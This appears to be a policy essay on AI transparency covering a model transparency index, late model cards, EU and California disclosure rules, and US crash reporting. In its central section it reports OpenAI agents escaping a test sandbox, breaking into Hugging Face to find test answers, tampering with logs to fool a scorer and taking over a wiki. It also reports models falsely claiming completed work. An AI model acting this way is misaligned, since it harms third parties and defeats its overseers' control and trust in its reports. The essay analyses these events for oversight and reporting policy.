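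The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly because the set of companies changed. Wan and colleagues present the fall as a deterioration, but the nine companies in both editions dropped only 6 points, from an average of 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average, and several companies scored in 2024 were no longer in the index.

The 6-point drop is also hard to interpret, because the indicators changed. Nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for saying that its language model could do "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

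According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting reports, so the index team compiled theirs from public material. This probably lowered their scores, since a company can disclose new facts in its own report.

The best evidence of decline comes from the indicators that did not change. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words) but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta had reported the number of chips it used but switched to reporting total chip-hours. Wan and colleagues present these as examples and do not total the scores on the nine unchanged indicators. The index therefore shows that disclosure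 was poor in 2025 and that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts, but not how far disclosure declined across the industry.

Companies more often reported what their models could do than what could go wrong. Of the 13 companies, 12 published capability evaluations, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap can inflate a model's scores.

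Some refusals to disclose information were boilerplate. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals. It said, for example, that details of its training data could help someone poison the data. Readers can assess that claim and ask whether it also justifies withholding the number of languages in the data.

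IBM scored 95, but almost all its answers followed the format of examples that the index team had supplied. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, though the team reports that these did not affect the scores. IBM did give real information, including an estimated cost of $10 million for its model.

### Late and missing cards

Even a detailed model card can't help people choose a model if it appears after they have adopted it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises the company had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google published a six-page card some weeks later. According to Fortune, the company called the accusation "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version of the model family was generally available. By that reasoning,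 a company can postpone the full report for as long as it calls a widely used model a preview. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised the delay and the "meager" safety information in the card.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card the same spring, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without one, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI didn't publish its first model card until August, together with a risk framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the card disappointing.

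xAI published a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, but stopped again after that. By then part of SpaceX, it released Grok 4.5 in July with no card and no safety test results, according to Forkast, a trade publication. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, again without a card at launch, as Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) noted. Free Systems includes Grok 4.6 in its collection, so a card may have appeared later.

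These two releases came after SB 53 took effect, and the act requires developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. A late card does not prove a violation, because the act applies only above its computing threshold and a developer may publish the required facts on its website without calling them a card. But a late card leaves outsiders unsure whether the company finished its safety tests before the release.

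### Europe's form and training-data summary

The European Union requires more technical detail than California, but most of it never reaches the public. The model documentation form in the AI Act's code of practice covers a model's size, architecture, distribution, licensing, acceptable uses, training process and training data, as well as the computing power and energy used to train it. The form designates some items for companies that build products on the model, and others for the AI Office or national authorities if they ask.

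Wan and colleagues point out that the code only encourages providers to consider publishing the same information. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the code. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, turns the code's requirements into a scoring matrix, so outsiders can at least use them as a checklist. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that this alone cannot create public trust.

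The exception is a summary of training data, which every provider must publish using the AI Office's template, whether or not it has signed the code. Providers name their large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, normally the top 10% by amount of content. They also describe their use of customer data and machine-generated data, and how they honor copyright opt-outs. For commercially licensed data, they need only state whether they have licensing agreements and what kinds of content these cover.

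Providers report dataset size on the template in very broad bands. For text, they tick a box for under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle band is 10,000 times the lower limit. AI21 Labs once volunteered a figure of 1.2 trillion, which would fall in that band, so a provider can fill in the template correctly and still reveal less than AI21 Labs did.

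A newspaper might find its website in a European summary, but a photographer could not look up a single picture. Summaries under California's separate training-data law, AB 2013, have the same limit. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a drawing may learn a dataset's source and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI is challenging the law, and a federal judge refused to temporarily block it. In November 2026, the company asked an appeals court to reverse that decision.

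Europe's rules may still improve disclosure. In the 2025 index, the 13 companies averaged only 15% on the properties of their training data, and eight scored zero. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries required by the rules to raise those scores. The Commission has been able to penalise providers only since August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

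### How to read one result

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the model is "unlikely" to reach any critical capability level, the company's term for a threshold of dangerous ability. To judge that result, a reader needs to know where the threshold lies, what the testers compared the model with, how hard they tried to bring out the ability (called elicitation), and how uncertain they were. Elicitation matters because a model may fail a hacking test with one attempt and no tools, then pass with 50 attempts and good tools.

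The card refers readers to Google's safety framework for the threshold. Google reasoned that it could rely on test results from Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any of the levels, because Flash was less capable than Pro. Readers have to look for information about elicitation in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers tests of Pro. The card's passage on the subject expresses uncertainty only through words such as "unlikely" and "confidence".

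Google's inference is reasonable if Flash is weaker than Pro at every dangerous task. But a model that is weaker on average may still be better at one of these tasks, and an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. Reusing results lets testers spend more effort on stronger models, but a card can then report a safety finding without a new test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* uses the method again, relying on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

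A number would be easier to check than "unlikely", though it needs the same context. xAI's 2025 risk framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (requests it should refuse) before release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the company did not disclose whether it had met this limit. Suppose a card reported that a model answered 6 of 200 such queries, or 3%. The model would pass, but with so few queries the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the true rate could be above the 5% limit.

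Elicitation could change the result much more. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, a user who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26

The same model would then answer 3% of single requests, and 26% of users who kept asking would eventually get an answer. A reader would also want a baseline, such as the previous model's rate or how easily someone could find the same answers with a search engine.

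### Long, complete, accurate and useful cards

A long system card can still lack something its developer promised, as GPT-6 Astra's allegedly does. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, under which it rates each new model from one to three for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings. OpenAI did rate the models under its older Preparedness Framework, where Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, but the watchdog objected that this framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied and that the newer framework explains how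 its existing practices fit the regulations.

Whether a card counts as complete depends on who wrote the list of what it should cover. Studies of cards barely examine whether the contents are accurate. Liang and colleagues' software could detect whether a card had an evaluation section, but not whether the scores in it were false. Developers get a point on the transparency index for disclosing a fact, and the scorers don't rerun any tests. To check accuracy, an outsider would need access to the model or the company's records.

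Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describe the models' limitations in nearly the same words. Both list possible hallucinations, continuing work on resistance to misuse, and occasional slowness, and each refers the reader to an older model's card for more. The models are related and may well share these faults, so the descriptions may be accurate, but they are of almost no use to a customer choosing between the two.

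A single added sentence can make a model card more useful. The original Flash-Lite card gave March 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Google later added that the cutoff may be January 2025 for some subjects. Anyone who relies on the model for recent facts needs to know this, and the addition is shorter than the standard text around it.

The record only partly supports the objection that a frank card attracts criticism, as a precise promise does. Critics faulted Google for a short card and xAI for having none. Forkast contrasted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card favourably with xAI's silence because the card described bad behaviour, including the model claiming work it had not done and taking destructive actions beyond what users wanted. The complaint about Astra likewise concerned missing ratings, not an embarrassing result that OpenAI had disclosed.

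Lawsuits give developers a better reason than bad press to be cautious about disclosure. Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of liability helps explain why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. They also noticed that the five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored near the middle of the index, as though they wanted to avoid the bottom but saw little to gain from the top. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of those that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks and may ask for evidence before they buy, so a frank card can help a supplier win a sale. Where customers don't ask, requiring every developer to publish results from the same specific tests would protect frank developers better than a general duty to describe risks, because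 their failures would appear next to their competitors'.

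## The Hugging Face intrusion and the definition of a reportable incident

Frameworks and system cards mostly cover risks that a developer has foreseen or tested for. The state laws separately require developers to report critical safety incidents. In July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into another company's systems. (An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) A California official told legislators in August that the event fell below the reporting threshold, though many people would expect an AI safety law to cover it.

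### What happened and who disclosed it

The other company was Hugging Face, the platform whose model cards Liang and colleagues surveyed. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in a test environment that should have had no open access to the internet. The agents got out and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could exchange information, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

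Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the company announced on 16 July that an automated intruder had carried out more than 17,000 actions in its systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, in a statement that called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI added seven bullet points to the statement a week later, while Hugging Face published a 23-page report.

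OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which the company acknowledged missing warning signs. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise that the board existed, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after fixing that problem.

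The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Three outside researchers also investigated, spending a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers studied what the agents did and why. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's own conduct therefore comes from OpenAI.

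### The four categories

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and "death or bodily injury" results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm on the scale of the act's 50-person or $1 billion limit.
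- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories all require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report under these categories until someone got hurt. An agent could also lock a hospital out of its records for a day without meeting their criteria, as long as no patient was harmed and the damage stayed under $1 billion.

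The Legislature deliberately narrowed the definition. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late changes to the bill limited some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". Arnold and Llerena object that under a law limited to deaths and massive damage, officials would mostly receive reports of events they already knew about. That is true of an event that kills 50 people, but less true of a single injury, which officials might never connect to an AI model unless the developer reported it.

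### Testing the event against the fourth category

The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. An incident must meet every element of that category to qualify. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July before the detailed reports came out, considered three of the elements and found room for doubt about each.

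The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. This looks like deceiving the company, but the agents may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, wrote that agents had tried to trick the software scoring the test into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

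That makes deception much easier to establish, but the statute also requires the deception to be aimed at the developer's "controls or monitoring". The state could argue that a log is a record OpenAI uses to monitor its models. OpenAI could answer that the agents were acting to raise their score, and that a scoring program is neither a control nor a monitor.

The law's exclusion for tests covers only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking within a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for a real attack on another company. Their reading of the exclusion fits the wording better and makes more sense as policy, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting almost any accident that happened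 during a test of something else.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking skills increase the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. An intrusion with little financial damage and no injuries is also far less severe than an event that kills more than 50 people.

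There is also a reasonable case that the incident did show an increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the agents had just done both on a small scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". But the statute does not specify what the risk must have increased from. The incident revealed a much greater risk than OpenAI believed there was in June, when it thought its tests were secure, but someone who already expected capable models to escape such tests would have learned less from it.

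Combining several uncertain conditions makes the whole category very hard to meet. Imagine that OpenAI's lawyers had put the chance of proving deception at 70%, the chance that the test exclusion did not apply at 80%, and the chance of proving increased catastrophic risk at 30%. If the three questions were independent, the chance that the event was reportable would be

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.17

The figures are invented, but a company with any similar figures could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena also object that the duty to report arises only once it is established that a model deceived its developer and how dangerous that was. Officials need a report to find out both of these things.

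### The state's answer in August

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That principle is sensible for crimes such as the theft of payroll records, which have little to do with AI safety, but it does not explain why the law should exclude an attack that the company's own models carried out.

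Snow's statement is strong evidence of how the agency understands the law, but it did not settle the question. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have had the evidence of log tampering. A court could also read the definition differently, and the attorney general enforces the act, not the emergency office. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

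The state would not have learned much from a report in any case. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires only the same brief items as New York's law. A description such as "Between 10 and 13 July, models under internal test entered another company's systems without permission" might have been enough. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but it does not have to.

Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know, including how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier signs. OpenAI's August account addressed all three, at least partly. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. SB 53 did not require any of these details, even for an event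 that met the threshold.

The public would not have seen the report either, because the statute exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Hugging Face could have filed its own report, as any member of the public can, but the emergency office only has to review reports from developers.

### The same event under European rules

European law led to a different result. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, the European regulator. The paper also warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

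The act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. It lists four kinds of outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines and treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate type of incident, with the first report due within five days. A break-in can therefore be reportable in Europe without an injury, a billion-dollar loss or proof that a model deceived its developer.

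The act and the code also contain conditions that the next event might not meet.

| What the duty depends on | The Hugging Face intrusion | How a later event could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model took part | GPT-5.6 Sol, already released, was one of the models | Only an unreleased model takes part, and the act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market |
| What kind of event it was | A break-in at another company | Agents misbehave outside the company without a clear security breach or serious harm |
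| Whether the developer signed the code | OpenAI had signed | The developer has not signed, so only the act's general definition applies |
| Whether the developer knows | Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it | No victim notices, and the developer's own monitoring misses the event |

A released model may have been involved only by chance. According to OpenAI, an internal research model that it never meant to release drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the act did not apply. Developers are likely to face this question again, because their most capable models are often unreleased.

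In May, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode fits neither of the code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. The damage to the wiki was minor, but it would have helped a regulator to learn in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI's agents were acting on outside websites without permission.

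A European report goes to the regulator, not the public. Still, the AI Office received information about a San Francisco company, and California officials believed SB 53 gave their state no right to that information. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might eventually get it from the Commission.

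### California's lawsuit

California could act without an incident report. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that, in the weeks before it, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into other systems, including foreign government databases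 that held sensitive health information.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The two totals may not count the same thing, since a brief escape that affected nobody outside the company could appear in one and not the other. Even if the figure of 80 is correct, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents. Under the act, a loss of control that doesn't injure or kill anyone is reportable only if it fits another category. The state's first annual summary of incidents, which it will begin producing in January 2027, could therefore leave out all 80.

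The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If so, even an investigator with subpoena power faced the same redaction and selective disclosure as the public. OpenAI may have had legitimate grounds for withholding some material, such as legal privilege or the risk of helping hackers, but no court has examined those grounds yet.

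Bonta brought the case under older laws, not directly under SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its nuisance law allows the state to stop conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. Neither law depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. To win its deception claim, the state will have to show that OpenAI's statements about its safety practices were misleading. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices.

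The fines could be modest. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named entities, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a single violation. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger for a company with as many customers as OpenAI. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could also cost it more than any fine.

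*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. The company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation it had commissioned, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what its developers intend). It also said it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general, which contradicts the complaint.

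The two sides' accounts of how OpenAI learned of the attack also seem to conflict. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own monitoring detected unusual activity and that the company then notified Hugging Face.

Bonta discussed the suit again in a 22 November newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No significant court filings appear to have been made since, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

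### A bad threshold, a narrow reading or evasion

When a serious event produces no mandatory report, the legislature may have drawn the threshold badly, so that even an honest company has nothing to file. The company may also have chosen the narrowest plausible reading of an ambiguous rule. Or it may have arranged the facts to stay below the threshold, for instance by labelling ordinary work as an evaluation or by leaving an investigation unfinished so that it never "discovers" an incident.

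The evidence on the Hugging Face intrusion, none of which depends on OpenAI's arguments, suggests that the law's reporting threshold was badly drawn. Two outside lawyers doubted that the law applied, the agency that receives the reports said it did not, and the Assembly's own analysis shows that legislators chose to make only incidents that cause harm reportable.

There is little sign that OpenAI relied on a narrow reading. It disclosed its involvement one day after discovering it, although California law did not clearly require it to. A spokesperson also said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. A company that wanted to stay quiet would probably have waited at least until the 15-day reporting deadline, if it reported at all. However, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could not be confident that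 its role would stay secret.

The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI arranged facts to avoid a report, either. The most awkward part of its account is that a team noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI blames weak escalation procedures, while the attorney general blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Both explanations reflect badly on the company, but neither implies that anyone was thinking about SB 53. Internal messages could show otherwise, and the state says OpenAI has not handed over enough material to assess what went wrong.

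The wiki incident looks worse for OpenAI. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says the company's leaders had known about it for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI confirmed its role only after the outside researchers published their findings. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incident, so this was selective disclosure rather than evasion of a reporting rule. But OpenAI has not always waited for outsiders. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

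Selective disclosure makes comparisons between companies unreliable. When KQED reported on the hack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. Other developers may have had none, may not have looked, or may have chosen not to disclose them. Under the unraveling argument, buyers and regulators should be most suspicious of the silent companies. In practice, as Arnold and Llerena warn, companies that volunteer information tend to attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI made a similar complaint about being singled out, though California is suing it over how it tested its models and described its safety practices, not for disclosing too much.

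Officials outside a company can also get basic facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, stated that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had used it only internally, and the danger arose before any release.

### Redrawing the threshold

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. Deception would still be one ground for a report, but they would no longer require it for events like this one. More generally, they want reporting to depend on whether an event would change what the government or the public believes about AI risk. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security.

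That test matches the purpose of reporting, but it is vague. A company could decide that an event was not unexpected, just as it can now decide that an event did not demonstrate materially increased risk. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency refine the definition through regulations and change them as people learned which events mattered.

A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. For example, the law could require a report whenever a frontier model enters a computer system outside the company without permission. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify. The German wiki incident might not, if the site allowed anyone to post. A rule that covered any agent leaving its test environment would catch both, along with many trivial escapes. Regulators face a similar choice with car crashes, where they have to decide how minor a collision companies must report.

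State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested could count without causing an injury. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53. The bill's annual outside audits might have made more difference, because an auditor could have asked about the warning signs in May.

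In its 21 August post asking California to strengthen SB 53, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Monitoring would address the failure OpenAI found in its own tests, where monitoring systems it used elsewhere had not been running. But unless the state also lowered the reporting threshold, developers would learn about more incidents without having to report them.

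Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it lobbied against heavier state requirements. The objection applies much more to monitoring than to reporting. OpenAI says its new safeguards need substantial engineering work and computing power, whereas a short, plain statement about an incident a company already knows about would take a few hours to write.

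Officials could still receive more reports than they can study. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a rule covering every attempt to get around a restriction could produce thousands of filings. Suppose 50 of 5,000 reports in a year described something important, and officials had time to study 500. If they could not tell from the summaries which ones mattered, they would find about five of the 50.

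Heavy penalties for failing to report can make this worse. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts argues that when fines for failing to report suspicious transactions are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting many that are barely suspicious, which makes it harder for investigators to pick out the real crimes. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million also applies to a failure to report an incident, so a broad and vague definition could give AI developers' lawyers good reason to file a bland paragraph about every irregularity.

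Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to limit the burden. Developers could report most events periodically and in aggregate, so that 1,200 agents on one message board would produce a single entry. For urgent events, they could send a brief notice at once and a full account after containing the damage. The state could reserve detailed reports for the most serious cases and have the power to investigate when a short report raised questions. It could also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by assessing less.

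## Driver-assistance and robotaxi crash reports

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set a far lower reporting threshold for cars than California did for AI models. Its Standing General Order 2021-01, issued in June 2021, requires carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes, including some as minor as a robotaxi scraping a kerb. The insurers' research body IIHS (2026) describes the order as the only national crash-reporting rule for these vehicles.

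The order treats driver assistance and automated driving systems differently. Driver assistance, or Level 2, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must supervise it throughout. Autopilot and the version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that Tesla sells to car owners are both Level 2. An automated driving system handles the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. Robotaxis count as automated driving systems even when a safety monitor rides along.

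A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, or if someone tried to turn it on in that time. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had handed control back to the driver a moment earlier. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
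|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report on this ground | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

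The deadline runs from the day a company receives notice of a crash. That notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and need not be verified. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

On the form, companies report how severe the injuries were, what the car was doing before the crash, how they learned of it and whether the system was on. The form ends with a narrative in the company's own words, which is one of the three fields for which companies may claim confidentiality. To withhold part of the narrative, a company must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA's lawyers a justification, a certificate and the full text. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims "narrowly tailored" and warns that it may reject them.

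### What changed in 2025

The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explained that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most notable crashes. Extending the deadline to five days therefore probably did little to hinder investigators.

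The amendment also narrowed what companies must report. A driver-assistance crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle needed towing. The old order covered every crash of an automated car, but the new one leaves out those in which another vehicle hits the automated car and does $1,000 of damage or less. NHTSA cut some fields from the form and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. It expects the annual paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

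Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing to report, a less conspicuous change that may matter more for compliance. A company that hid a crash would previously have had to file a false statement, but now it can file nothing, just as a company with no crashes does. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but objected that the new version did little about underreporting.

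In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May, NHTSA sought approval to continue the order for three years without further changes. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes

Tesla filed reports on 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026. It withheld every narrative until May 2026, while its competitors published theirs. The rest of the form was public, so readers could already see that the injuries were few and minor, and that the Tesla was standing still in six of the crashes, which suggested that somebody else had hit it. The software might have been at fault in the other 11.

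The narratives, which Electrek published in full, reduce that number considerably:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stopped Tesla | 6 |
| Another vehicle hit a Tesla moving at 6 mph or less | 2 |
| Tesla's software drove into a fixed or parked object | 5 |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road, or a tyre burst on uneven pavement | 2 |

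Only the five collisions with objects look like clear failures of the software. The cars hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck, mostly at very low speed. The most serious injury occurred when an SUV ran into the back of a Tesla moving forward at 2 mph, though Electrek wonders whether the software's hesitant driving contributes to such collisions. These accounts come from Tesla, which has an interest in describing a crash as someone else's fault.

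The most important discovery was that two of the crashes happened under remote control. In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped and would not continue, so the safety monitor asked for help. An operator took over remotely and drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 another operator, called in for the same kind of problem, hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In the public data, the software had appeared to hit a fixed object in both crashes. The narratives cleared the software of both collisions but revealed a weakness in the backup Tesla relies on when its software gets stuck. Anyone deciding whether the cars were ready to run without a monitor on board would have found this useful.

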